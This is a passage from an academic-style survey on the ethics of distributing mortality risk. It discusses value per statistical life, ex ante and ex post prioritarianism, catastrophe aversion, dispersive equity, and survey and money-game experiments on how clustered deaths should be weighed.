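Governments usually assess safety measures with cost-benefit analysis, which converts risks of death into money. The *value per statistical life* (VSL) is the rate at which a person would trade money for a small reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $800 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $8 million, about the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. In the standard method, the analyst multiplies the expected number of deaths by a single VSL. Eliminating the danger in A, B or C is then worth exactly one VSL, with no premium for avoiding a double death or for sharing the risk equally.

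In theory, each person has a different VSL. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare cost-benefit analysis based on these individual values with the main social welfare functions. Suppose that a living person's well-being is the square root of their wealth and a dead person's is zero. A person's VSL is then twice their wealth divided by their chance of survival. Someone with an even chance of dying has a VSL about twice that of an equally wealthy person who is almost certain to survive, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Because of this *dead-anyway effect*, cost-benefit analysis gives priority to people at high risk, and Adler and colleagues prove that it therefore favours transfers that equalise risk between people of equal wealth.

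This result depends on how the analyst measures benefits. The *equivalent variation* is the change in wealth that would be as good or as bad for a person as the policy itself. The *compensating variation* is the amount that the person could pay after the policy, or would need to receive, to be as well off as before. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have $100,000 and a policy equalises their risks of 0.5 and 0.25. With the square-root function, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

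| Measure | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent variation | +$56,250 | −$30,556 | +$25,694 |
| Compensating variation | +$36,000 | −$44,000 | −$8,000 |

Even with equivalent variations, the result applies only to transfers that start from the status quo. In an example from Adler and colleagues, two people each have an income of 100 and a 0.3 chance of survival. One policy would change their chances to 0.1 and 0.9, another to 0.4 and 0.6. The expected number of survivors is the same under both, but the equivalent variations add up to 687 for the unequal policy and 232 for the more equal one.

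Differences in wealth can also reverse the preference for equal risks. If Ann has $100,000 and a 0.5 risk of death, her VSL is $400,000. If Bob has $300,000 and a 0.25 risk, his is $800,000. The analyst would then move risk from Bob to Ann, who is already in more danger. The ex ante prioritarian function favours equal risks between people of equal wealth, but it guarantees this for people of unequal wealth only when φ is the logarithm and the dead have zero well-being. The logarithm then separates each person's expected well-being into a term for the chance of survival and a term for wealth, so wealth cannot affect how the planner ranks transfers of risk.

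The utilitarian and ex post prioritarian functions give no priority to people at higher risk. Lowering someone's risk by 1 in 1,000 has the same value whether their initial risk is low or high, so shifting risk between people of equal wealth leaves the score unchanged.

Adler and colleagues find that the transformed functions produce the same conflict Keeney found. If everyone has the same wealth, a planner with a concave h is averse to catastrophe but opposes equalising risks when they are independent. A planner with a convex h has the opposite attitudes.

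| Method | More equal risks, equal wealth | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, one VSL for everyone | Neutral | Neutral |
| Cost-benefit analysis, individual VSLs | In favour, for equivalent variations from the status quo | Neutral |
| Utilitarian | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian | In favour | Neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian | Neutral | Neutral |
| Transformed, concave h | Against, if risks are independent | Averse |
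| Transformed, convex h, including an inequality-averse equivalent | In favour, if risks are independent | Accepting |

"Neutral" in the last column means that the planner doesn't care how deaths cluster when individual risks stay the same. A neutral planner can still choose the more catastrophic policy. For example, an ex ante prioritarian will equalise independent risks, which makes the death toll more variable, as Keeney's proof implies.

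Even a concave h guarantees catastrophe aversion only if everyone has the same wealth. Suppose h is the square root of total well-being. Ann is much richer than Bob, so her survival adds 4 to the total and his adds 1. If Ann is certain to die and Bob to live, the score is √1, or 1. If there is an even chance that both live or both die, the expected score is half of √5, or about 1.12. The planner prefers the shared risk, although it is more catastrophic, because Ann's death takes away most of the total well-being.

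With a transformed function, the value of protecting one person depends on what happens to others as well as on that person's own risk and wealth. Adler and colleagues describe three people, Joe, Jane and Sally, and a policy that saves Joe from an event with a probability of 0.25. Each person has a well-being of 10 if alive and 5 if dead, because the dead still leave something to their heirs, and the transformation h takes the logarithm of total well-being. If the event would also kill Jane and Sally, saving Joe raises the total from 15 to 20 and adds 0.072 to the expected score. If Jane and Sally would survive, saving him raises the total from 25 to 30 and adds only 0.046. Joe benefits equally in both cases, but the planner values saving him over 50% more when the others die.

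## Formulas that value equal risk and dispersed deaths separately

A transformed function uses a single curve to set the planner's attitude to both equal risks and clustered deaths. The alternative is to score each aim separately and add the scores, weighted by importance. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* combines deaths, equality of risks and equality of fates in one model. Sarin uses a similar formula that is simple enough to calculate by hand.

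### Three scores and their weights

Suppose d people out of n die. Sarin's example gives a policy three scores:

- *Deaths*: the average of −(d/n)², a concave function that penalises catastrophes.
- *Equal fates*: the average of ((2d − n)/n)², which is 1 if everyone lives or everyone dies and 0 if exactly half die.
- *Equal risks*: the sum of the gaps between each person's risk and the average risk, with a minus sign in front.

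The planner multiplies these by weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1, and ranks policies by the total. For the two doctors, the scores are:

| Prospect | Deaths (α) | Equal fates (β) | Equal risks (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared fate | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B: victim drawn by lot | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate risks | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: Ann alone | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |

How the planner resolves Keeney's conflict now depends on the size of γ relative to α. Suppose the planner gives no weight to equal fates. With α at 0.95 and γ at 0.05, "Ann alone" scores −0.288 and "separate risks" scores −0.356, so the planner leaves the whole risk on Ann. With α at 0.8 and γ at 0.2, the scores are −0.4 and −0.3, so the planner shares the risk. The ranking switches when γ is one eighth of α.

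The weights also determine how the planner ranks the three prospects in which Ann and Bob face equal risks. Sarin finds that all three tie if β is a quarter of α. If β is larger than that, the planner ranks the shared fate first and the draw last, and if β is smaller, the order reverses.

The scores for deaths and for equal fates are both quadratic functions of the share of people who die, d/n. When expected deaths stay the same, only their combined effect matters, which is (4β − α) times the average of (d/n)². A wish for equal fates therefore cancels some of the aversion to catastrophe, and the planner is left with a single concave, linear or convex function of deaths. Only the score for equal risks adds something that Keeney's planner could not express.

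That score doesn't always improve when risks become more equal. If four people's risks are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, bringing the first two to 0.5 each leaves the sum of the gaps at 0.8. Sarin notes that other measures are possible, and squared gaps would avoid this fault. The weights also have different effects in groups of different sizes, so a planner who chooses them by thinking about two doctors can't simply apply them to a city. For two people, γ has to be above one eighth of α before the planner prefers independent, equal risks to one certain death. For a hundred people, it only has to be above one 20,000th of α.

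Sarin also disagrees with Keeney and Winkler about whether expected utility can account for equal risk. Keeney and Winkler include it in an expected utility model, which they apply to whole decision strategies. Sarin argues that this leads to contradictions because, as Diamond had pointed out, an average score cannot be higher for a coin toss between two equally bad deaths than for either death alone.

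The difficulty remains even if the planner works out everyone's overall risk first. To place risks of 0.6 and 0.4 on a utility scale, an analyst would compare them with a gamble between equal risks and certain death for Ann, and ask what chance of equal risks would make the two equally good. The only consistent answer is 0.8, because that gamble gives Ann an overall risk of 0.6. The answer would be the same however strongly people felt about large inequalities compared with small ones. Sarin therefore uses expected utility for deaths and equal fates, and then weighs the result against equal risks without further averaging.

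### Which demands are compatible?

A planner can also start from demands that seem reasonable and check whether any ranking satisfies them all. Peter Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) did this with six axioms for a society of two people. The axioms concern how a given number of expected deaths is distributed over the four possible outcomes: both live, both die, only the first dies, or only the second dies. Fishburn identified the largest sets of compatible axioms, both for rankings in general and for rankings based on expected utility.

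Gajdos and colleagues explain that Fishburn's axioms distinguish between a planner who wants to avoid catastrophes, one who wants people to share a common fate, and one who is indifferent. The first ranks A below B, the second ranks A above B, and the third ranks them equally, so no planner can hold two of these attitudes at once.

Other demands clash only in combination. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, gives an example that involves three of them:

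- Separate risks are better than certain death for Ann alone.
- Certain death for Ann alone is better than a shared fate.
- The planner maximises the expected value of a function of deaths.

The move from "Ann alone" to "separate risks" changes the fatality distribution in exactly the same way as the move from "separate risks" to "shared fate". If a planner who maximises expected utility approves of the first move, they must also approve of the second, and so must rank "shared fate" above "Ann alone", where Ann is certain to die.

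Any two of the three demands can be met together. Sarin's formula satisfies the two preferences but not the third demand. With weights of 5/6 on deaths and 1/6 on equal risks, the draw scores −0.21, separate risks −0.31, Ann's certain death −0.38 and the shared fate −0.42.

Fishburn and Philip Straffin took a more general approach in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989), comparing complete descriptions of who might die together. They again looked for the largest compatible sets of axioms. For twenty people, a complete description requires more than a million probabilities, one for nearly every possible group of victims. Sarin's formula needs only 39 numbers for the same twenty people, enough to determine the individual risks and the fatality distribution.

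Fishburn and Straffin identified when a planner can rely only on individual risks and the fatality distribution. Suppose two people, or two groups of the same size, exchange some of the probability of dying alongside one set of people for the same probability of dying alongside another. Individual risks and the fatality distribution don't change. If the planner's ranking is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps, the planner can rely on these alone if and only if the planner is indifferent to every such exchange.

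### Dying alone or with others

Gajdos and colleagues reject that condition because it leaves no room for what they call *shared destinies*, a concern for how many others a person dies with. Their example is a factory with four shifts. Each shift has a 1 in 8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident can happen. Ann works shifts 1 and 2, Bob works shift 3 and Cara works shift 4. Two colleagues, Dan and Eve, always work together, and the manager can choose their shifts:

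| Dan and Eve's shifts | Chance of dying alone | Chance of dying in a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Ann 1/4 | Dan and Eve 1/4 each, Bob and Cara 1/8 each |
| 1 and 2 | Bob and Cara 1/8 each | Ann, Dan and Eve 1/4 each |
| 2 and 3 | Ann and Cara 1/8 each | Dan and Eve 1/4 each, Ann and Bob 1/8 each |

Each worker's overall risk is the same under all three rosters, and so is the fatality distribution, with a 1/2 chance of no deaths, 1/4 of one and 1/4 of three. Sarin's formula therefore gives the rosters the same score. Gajdos and colleagues prefer the roster with shifts 2 and 3. It spreads the risk of dying alone over two people, whereas shifts 3 and 4 put it all on one. It also spreads the risk of dying in a group of three more evenly than shifts 1 and 2 do.

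They add a third part to the formula, alongside the parts for individual risks and the number of deaths. For each group size k, it penalises people's probabilities of dying in a group of exactly k, and the penalty is larger if those probabilities differ between people. A weight h(k) reflects how much the planner minds deaths in groups of that size. If the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities and all the weights are 1, the roster with shifts 2 and 3 has a penalty of 0.1875, while the other two tie at 0.219. A planner who gives more weight to dying alone will break the tie in favour of shifts 1 and 2, because Ann is then no longer the only person at risk of dying alone.

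This extra term matters only to a planner who cares how evenly people share the risk of dying alone, which is a narrower concern than the one used to motivate it. Gajdos and colleagues say that soldiers might do better to patrol in groups because death is easier to face in company, even if individual risks and the fatality distribution stay the same. But their model counts everyone the hazard kills as dying together, so people's chances of dying alone always add up to the probability of exactly one death. In the factory, that total is 1/4 for every roster. A planner who only thinks it worse to die alone can therefore use an ordinary function of the number of deaths and make a single death count for more.

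The model also accounts only for how many people die together, not who they are. Gajdos and colleagues acknowledge that it is worse for a child to lose both parents at once, but their axiom treats people as interchangeable, so the model cannot reflect this.

### Fairness between groups

Suppose a hazard will kill two people from a group of two miners and two fishers. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether both miners or both fishers die. Under another, one miner and one fisher die, each chosen by lot. Under either policy, everyone's risk is 1/2 and nobody dies alone. Even the formula of Gajdos and colleagues gives the two policies the same score, although only the first kills everyone in one occupation.

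The wish to spread deaths across groups is called *dispersive equity*. Fishburn and Straffin noted that earlier work had left it out, and Fishburn and Sarin developed it in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (1991). They distinguish it from the harm of large death tolls and from three other kinds of equity, which concern the risks of individuals, the risks of groups and the outcome for society. These ideas overlap, but the example of the miners and fishers shows that equal risks for individuals and groups don't guarantee that deaths will be dispersed. Equal protection in the hurricane example doesn't ensure this either, because the storm still destroys one whole city if it strikes.

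Whether dispersal is desirable depends on the kind of group. If the four people are two married couples, the policy that kills one person from each couple leaves two people bereaved, while the coin toss leaves none. Schelling's argument for letting a family fly together would then favour the coin toss. Anyone using a formula for dispersive equity therefore has to decide which groups count and whether it is better for their members to live or die together.

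People may also accept a higher risk in return for some benefit. In *Fairness and Social Risk I* (1994), Fishburn and Sarin consider benefits and risks together, for both individuals and groups. They continued this work in *Fairness and Social Risk II* (1997). Their analysis uses the idea of envy. If Ann's job is more dangerous than Bob's but better paid, and neither wants to swap, their unequal risks may be fair. Equal risks may be unfair if only one of them benefits from the hazard.

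*Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) suggests that measures of ex ante equity should also account for past inequity. For example, residents of a town that has had a chemical plant nearby for decades could argue that the next plant should go elsewhere, even if that makes current risks less equal.

### Bovens's four concerns

Bovens calls his approach the *Distribution View*. He starts from the three hazards in the contaminated-food example, which correspond to A, B and C, and calls them *correlated*, *anti-correlated* and *focused* risks. If the government regulates the food, all three people are sure to survive, but the cost lowers each person's well-being from 1 to 2/3. Average well-being is 2/3 under each hazard and under regulation, so a utilitarian has no reason to regulate any of the hazards.

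A planner who cares about distribution has two reasons to regulate each of the three kinds of risk. Correlated and anti-correlated risks both leave everyone in danger. A correlated risk could also cause a catastrophe, and an anti-correlated risk is sure to produce unequal outcomes. A focused risk produces both unequal prospects and unequal outcomes. If the budget will not cover all three, the planner has to decide which concern matters most: the danger to each individual, catastrophes, unequal prospects or unequal outcomes.

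Bovens measures all four with the same kind of average, which has an adjustable strength that sets how much extra weight low numbers get. At zero, it is an ordinary average. At 1/2, it works like the equally distributed equivalent with the square root. At 2/3, it uses cube roots, which give low numbers still more weight.

The planner uses these averages to value each policy in two ways. The ex ante value comes from averaging each person's possible outcomes, then averaging across people. The ex post value comes from averaging across people within each outcome, then averaging across outcomes. The overall value is a sum of the two, weighted in proportion to the total strength of the planner's ex ante and ex post concerns.

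Suppose a planner cares only about unequal prospects, an ex ante concern, and catastrophes, an ex post one. For the two doctors, the values are:

| Strength of each concern | A: shared fate | B: victim drawn by lot | C: Ann alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Unequal prospects 2/3, catastrophes 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Unequal prospects 1/2, catastrophes 2/3 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

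The draw always comes first because it satisfies both concerns. The planner's ranking of the other two depends entirely on which concern is stronger.

### Does a mixture inherit the faults of its parts?

A planner may want to rank A above B because the doctors share the same fate in A, and B above C because both doctors have a chance in B. A purely ex post criterion cannot rank B above C, and a purely ex ante criterion cannot rank A above B, so Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of the two kinds of criterion in 1997. Fleurbaey objects that such a sum "adds up the drawbacks of the two combined criteria."

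The two prioritarian functions illustrate the objection. Suppose a planner uses the square root, takes the average score per person, and gives the ex ante and ex post versions equal weight. A and B both score 0.604. An injury that is certain to leave each doctor with a well-being of 0.3 scores √0.3, or 0.548, so the planner prefers B to the injury. But once B has happened, either result scores only 0.5, which is less than the injury scores. The ex ante function has the same fault.

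If the injury instead leaves each doctor at 0.4, it scores 0.632, and the planner overrules the doctors' shared preference for A, which is the mistake the ex post function makes. Changing the weights only moves the point at which the planner switches from one mistake to the other. For almost any level of injury between 0.25 and 0.5, the planner still makes one of them.

A better ex post component removes one of the faults. If the planner uses the expected equally distributed equivalent for that component, and for the ex ante component applies the same kind of average to people's prospects, A scores 0.5, B 0.375 and C 0.25. The planner now respects the doctors' preference for A over an injury that leaves them at 0.4. But B still ranks above an injury that leaves them at 0.3, even though each possible outcome of B is only as good as leaving each of them at 0.25.

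Every mixture that gives any weight to equal chances has this last fault. An impartial planner thinks Ann's death is as bad as Bob's, so every possible result of B is as good as the certain result of C. Dominance then requires the planner to be indifferent between B and C. Anyone who prefers a fair draw must either give up dominance or, as Broome proposed, count unfairness as a harm to the victim.

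Fleurbaey also questions whether a fair draw deserves any weight of its own. Suppose a sealed device contains the name of the doctor who will live. An impartial planner who could read the name would not care whether it was Ann's or Bob's, so it should not matter if the name is hidden. Fleurbaey argues that a coin about to be tossed is much the same, since one doctor is bound to win and nobody yet knows which. On this view, the draw is valuable mainly because it prevents favouritism, such as choosing Ann because she is the niece of the king's butler. Someone who thinks a person is owed a real chance will not accept this, but his account explains much of the appeal of lotteries without a separate score for equal risks.

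Many people seem to care about both kinds of fairness, though not necessarily in fixed proportions. In an experiment reported by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, subjects most often chose the option that was fair ex ante while the outcome was uncertain, then switched to the one that was fair ex post once they knew the outcome.

### Where the weights come from

A planner who accepts these faults still has to choose the weights. Bovens argues that the right weights depend on the subject. If the worst outcome is death, avoiding catastrophes may matter most, but if it is a ruinous medical bill, the planner may care more about inequality. A college choosing between a reliable admissions test and one that leaves much to chance should use the reliable test, even though the other gives applicants more equal prospects. Bovens also thinks it reasonable to spend on safety for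 many urban cyclists before spending on safety for a few base-jumpers, who chose to take a high risk.

In these last two examples, however, the reasons are merit and personal responsibility, which are not among the formula's four concerns. Of those four, only the danger to each individual favours focused risks over anti-correlated ones. A planner could reach the right ranking by giving that concern more weight, but the extra weight would then be a proxy for merit or responsibility.

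Bovens suggests that planners can find their weights by stating how strongly they hold each concern and ranking some example policies. A computer then works out which weights would produce that ranking. If these differ from the stated weights, the planners revise the weights or the ranking until they match. This can expose inconsistencies, but it cannot settle a disagreement between two consistent planners when one ranks the shared fate above Ann's certain death and the other ranks it below. Such disagreements may be common. Gajdos and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Bian and Keller, who found that Chinese and American respondents agreed about which health and safety policies were fair but disagreed about which were best.

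## Should clustered deaths count for more? Arguments and experiments

Planners can be fully consistent and still disagree about how bad it is for many people to die at once, so anyone who wants to give clustered deaths extra weight needs a moral reason. The legal scholar Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. In 2007 Sunstein compared three hazards, which Rheinberger and Treich quote. Each has 200 expected deaths:

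| Chance that people die | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 million |
| 1 in 2 | 400 |
| Certain | 200 |

Sunstein would give priority to the hazard that could kill 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population. Sunstein argues that losing that many people would do society much more than a million times the harm of losing 200. Sunstein also feared that governments would deal with this hazard last, because people tend to neglect very unlikely dangers. But a planner who goes by expected deaths already corrects for that neglect by treating the three hazards as equally urgent, so the case for extra weight depends on the claim that harm grows faster than the number of deaths.

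### Counting the further harm directly

If most of a country's population died, the survivors would lose hospitals, courts and food supplies. A planner can count this loss as harm to the survivors, without adding a penalty for the number of deaths itself.

Even so, harm to the survivors adds at most half to the expected loss if nothing worse than death can happen to them. About 100 million Americans would survive Sunstein's worst case, so the harm to the present population would be equivalent to at most 300 million deaths instead of 200 million, and the expected loss would rise from 200 lives to at most 300. To justify more than one and a half times the usual weight, a planner would have to include harm to other countries or later generations, or the loss of something that has value beyond its contribution to anyone's well-being.

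In Stefánsson's village, losing one doctor would be tragic, but losing both would be catastrophic. Stefánsson argues that losses are often catastrophic because they destabilise a society or an ecosystem, so Keeney's definition of catastrophic risk is plausible only if "fatality" is read very broadly, perhaps to include any loss of welfare. A planner who counts such effects directly will prefer a coin toss between the two doctors to a shared hazard, as in the earlier case of the thousand villagers who would each lose a little well-being without a doctor.

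When victims have different roles, a penalty on clustering itself can miss the harm their deaths do to others. Suppose two villages have two doctors each, and one doctor from each village travels to a conference in the same car. If the car crashes and kills them both, each village still has a doctor, so separate cars would not reduce the expected number of deaths among patients. If one village instead loses both its doctors in unrelated accidents a month apart, it has nobody to treat the sick. A planner who penalises accidents by their size would give extra weight to the car crash but not to the village's loss, because each of those accidents killed only one person.

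Large accidents can also kill or overwhelm the people who would have helped. Suppose a district's hospitals can treat 50 casualties at a time, and a tenth of treated patients die, compared with half of untreated ones. Ten accidents with 20 casualties each then lead to 20 deaths. One accident with 200 casualties leads to 80, because 150 people go without treatment. The further harm here is more deaths, so a careful estimate of expected deaths already includes it. Governments face this problem in practice. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, notes that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once estimated that a major earthquake in California would kill between 3,000 and 23,000 people, and considered the country essentially unprepared.

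Separate accidents also give people time to learn. After one boiler explodes, the owners of similar boilers can replace theirs, but if all the boilers explode on the same day, the owners have no time to do so. Sunstein similarly argues that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. The planner can also count the benefit of time to learn, as the number of deaths it is likely to prevent.

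### A penalty on the number itself

Even after the planner has counted all these effects, clustered deaths may still seem worse. Stefánsson contrasts a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning, with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010, which few would call a catastrophe. A planner could count the mourning as a harm, but Linnerooth-Buyer reports the common objection that policy would then depend on how many people a hazard frightens instead of how many it kills.

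A planner who applies a penalty to the number of deaths must also decide which deaths to count together. In a simplified version of Stefánsson's example, exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and each day there is an independent 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155 people. Both hazards have one expected death a day. Suppose the planner scores d deaths as −d². If the planner scores each day separately, the expected daily score is −1 for the roads and −155 for the trains, so the trains appear 155 times as bad. If the planner scores the total for a year, the expected scores are about −133,000 and −189,000, so the trains appear only 1.4 times as bad.

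Both calculations cover the same accidents and differ only in the accounting period. A planner could choose the period by asking how long a community needs to recover from a loss, but that question concerns further harm, which the planner has already counted.

Linnerooth-Buyer thinks a penalty on large numbers of deaths is open to the moral objection that it values lives more when people lose them together, and finds it more acceptable to dislike hazards in which a single chance event decides the fate of a whole group and the members have little control. An example from Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) partly illustrates the difference. Two drugs work equally well, but both may cause cancer. One gives each of 1,000 patients an independent 1 in 1,000 risk. The other has a 1 in 10 chance of giving every patient a 1 in 100 risk, and is otherwise harmless. Each patient's overall risk is the same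 with either drug. If every cancer is fatal, the chance of ten or more deaths is about one in nine million with the first drug and 5% with the second.

Someone who dislikes group draws could prefer that 1,000 people each face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk rather than share a hazard that might kill them all. The same person could also prefer those separate risks to a 1 in 2 risk for each of two people. Keeney's proof implies that no function of the number of deaths allows both preferences. Linnerooth-Buyer replies that expected utility theory is the wrong test of rationality here, because it ignores how the odds arise.

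The reply allows for these preferences, but it doesn't show that separate risks give people more control. A patient who takes the first drug has no more influence over the result than one who takes the second. Drivers have some control over their own safety, but people struck by lightning one at a time have almost none. If control is what matters, the planner should give people more of it, whether or not their deaths would be clustered.

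### When everyone accepts the gamble

Suppose a thousand islanders can have a gas supply that would add 0.001 to each person's well-being, on a scale where a life counts as 1. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance that it will explode and kill everyone. The expected loss to each islander is 0.0005, about half the gain, so they all want the gas. A planner who triples the weight of deaths in large accidents counts the loss as 0.0015 and forbids the gas. The same planner would allow a gas supply that gave each islander a separate 1 in 2,000 risk of death.

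Under Fleurbaey's principle of Pareto for equal risk, the planner may not overrule the islanders. They will either all live or all die, so they are in the same position as one person deciding whether to take a risk.

The best reply is that people care about more than their own well-being. Linnerooth-Buyer cites Amartya Sen's idea of *commitment*, a readiness to pay to reduce other people's suffering even when it doesn't affect one's own welfare. An islander might accept a 1 in 2,000 risk of death but not the same risk that the island's language will die out with its last speakers. If all the islanders feel this way, a planner who considers only their expected well-being will approve the gas against their wishes.

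Linnerooth-Buyer makes a similar point about cost-benefit analysis. It is neutral towards clustering only if the people at risk care about nothing but their chances of survival, and if nobody else would pay to protect them. Economists have long recognised that both assumptions are too restrictive. If people would pay more to prevent a shared disaster, the analyst must include the extra amount, because the method is based on respecting people's preferences.

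This is a good reason to give some clustered deaths extra weight, but it depends on what would be lost along with the victims. If ten million people elsewhere spoke the islanders' language, it would survive the explosion. In that case, a planner who tripled the weight of all large accidents would still be overruling the islanders without a reason they accept.

### Who bears the risk, and how many people die

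Avoiding clusters can also put some people in much more danger than others. Fleurbaey cites Keeney on this point and regards it as a conflict with the most basic idea of fairness in sharing risk. Consider a lorry with a dangerous cargo that can pass through a city or a small town. Each route has 0.01 expected deaths:

| Route | Residents | Chance of an accident | Deaths in an accident | Each resident's risk |
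|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Small town | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

A catastrophe-averse planner sends the lorry through the town, where each resident faces a thousand times the risk that each city resident would face if it went through the city. But the planner can often reduce this unfairness without making large accidents more likely. If there are ten similar towns and the planner picks one at random for each journey, every resident's risk per journey falls to 1 in a million, and an accident still kills no more than 100 people. This is the same solution as drawing one victim by lot. It works for lorries but not for chemical plants, which can't be moved regularly from town to town.

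Another objection is that giving clustered deaths extra weight leads to more deaths overall. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1988), whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, held that public decision-makers have a moral duty to "save as many lives as possible", which implies that a death should count the same whether or not it is part of a cluster. Suppose a budget can prevent either ten expected deaths on the roads or six from a rare industrial disaster. A planner who doubles the weight of deaths in disasters chooses the second, and on average four more people die.

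Such choices are common, because most premature deaths in rich countries happen one at a time. According to Linnerooth-Buyer, the individual risks from causes such as heart disease, smoking and obesity in the United States were at least a hundred times those from hurricanes, air crashes and nuclear accidents. But when expected deaths are equal, the duty to save lives does not favor either option. A planner who accepts this duty can therefore use clustering to break ties, but cannot let more people die to avoid clustered deaths.

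Linnerooth-Buyer replies that almost any public or private money could have saved lives if spent differently. A strict duty to save as many lives as possible would rule out every programme that didn't extend life, including schools and parks. This shows that governments may sometimes trade lives for other benefits, but not that avoiding clusters is one of those benefits. A planner who would accept more deaths to avoid clusters still has to explain what people gain.

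### The value of sharing a fate

Schelling's family would rather fly together than leave some members to mourn, which suggests that clustering can sometimes be good. Richard Zeckhauser applied this idea to whole communities in 1976. As Linnerooth-Buyer reports, he reasoned that people might be willing to pay less in total to prevent a catastrophic hazard, because there is less suffering if families and communities die together.

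Suppose a village has 200 people, each with five close friends or relatives there. If a disease kills half the villagers at random, the survivors suffer about 250 bereavements in total. If a shared hazard is equally likely to kill everyone or nobody, expected deaths are also 100, but no villager is left to grieve for another.

This argument applies only when the victims are close to each other. An aircraft full of strangers leaves behind as many grieving relatives as the same number of deaths in separate accidents, so discounting all large accidents would be as crude as penalizing them all. Even in the village, the survivors of the disease can help each other and keep the community going, whereas the shared hazard may end it. The planner has to compare the survivors' grief with the possible loss of the village, and can't tell from the number of deaths which is worse.

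### What people choose when asked

In several experiments, people have chosen between hazards like the ones in Keeney's proof. In the survey by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 100 of 118 people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of a hundred to independent risks. But when Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the comparison, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. Rheinberger and Treich report both counts.

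Chance cannot explain the difference. If the 53 participants were a random sample, the true share who favour independent risks would probably be between two-thirds and nine-tenths, compared with 15% in the earlier study. The wording, the setting or the kind of people who took part must have made a large difference, so neither figure reliably measures what the public thinks.

The choice is also a poor test of risk equity, since individual risks are equal under both options. Those who chose the independent risks may have done so without any concern for equal risks, because they liked the 37% chance that nobody would die or disliked choosing an option that was certain to kill someone.

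Keller and Sarin tested equal risks more directly with a question about 100 islanders, 50 in the north and 50 in the south, and a disease that will kill each of them with a probability of 15% unless they receive a serum. There are only 3,000 milligrams. A public health officer can give everyone 30 milligrams, which lowers each person's risk to 10%, or give 60 milligrams to each northerner and nothing to the southerners:

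| Policy | Northerners' risk | Southerners' risk | Expected deaths | Variance of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doses | 10% | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Northerners only | 5% | 15% | 10 | 8.75 |

The risks are independent, so equal doses make the fatality distribution more catastrophic, as Keeney's proof implies. Of the 53 people, 52 chose the equal doses. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and Rheinberger and Treich report that the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

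The result is strong evidence that people want to share protection fairly, but it is little help in estimating how much clustering they would accept in return, because equal doses raise the variance by only about 3%. For a planner who scores d deaths as −d², the extra spread is as bad as roughly 0.01 more expected deaths, so even someone strongly averse to catastrophe could easily choose equal doses. Favouring the north may also have looked like discrimination against a region, which is a different objection from unequal individual risks.

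In a harder test, the equal doses would all come from one batch, with a 10% chance that the batch was faulty and everyone died. Each islander's risk would still be 10%, but the variance in the number of deaths would be 900 instead of 9. Someone who still chose equal doses would be accepting a much greater risk of catastrophe to keep the risks equal.

Rheinberger and Treich's wider review found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, though in most of the studies people did not have to weigh clustering against equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich also warn against generalising from hypothetical choices. Nobody lives or dies as a result of the answers, few people are used to making decisions for a whole society, and researchers usually tell participants to ignore what the policies would cost. The majority preference can even reverse when the same outcomes are described as lives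 saved instead of lives lost.

These surveys can still show which considerations people recognise, and the near-unanimous choice of equal doses is unlikely to be just an effect of wording. But a planner can't use them to determine how heavily to weigh clustering. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error, but it would not fix the problems with the questions or show that the majority's view is morally right.

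### Experiments with real money

Researchers can't risk people's lives, but they can let them win or lose money. In one version of the *dictator game*, a participant chooses between gambles that affect themselves and another player. One gamble might give both players $5 or both $50 on a coin toss, like the doctors' shared fate. Another might use the coin toss to decide which player gets $5 and which gets $50, like the draw by lot.

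Brock and colleagues (2013) studied choices of this general kind. Rheinberger and Treich report that many participants wanted to give both players equal chances, but that neither equal chances nor equal outcomes alone could explain the pattern of choices. This supports planners who give some weight to both, though it doesn't show that they should.

The evidence on whether people like to win and lose together is mixed. López-Vargas (2014) found that participants took substantially more risk when the outcomes would be fair, but experiments by Brennan and colleagues (2008) and by Bolton and Ockenfels (2010) did not support this. People may treat gains and losses differently. Rohde and Rohde (2011) found signs that people prefer their chances of a gain to be independent of other people's. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against an independent loss than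 against a shared one, which suggests they minded the shared loss less.

In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) tested shared losses with 91 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome. Each had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it, and stated the most they would pay to remove the risk. In one version, each person had a separate random draw. In the other, a single draw decided whether everyone in the session lost their money. All participants answered for both versions, in random order, and the experimenters then picked one version to carry out.

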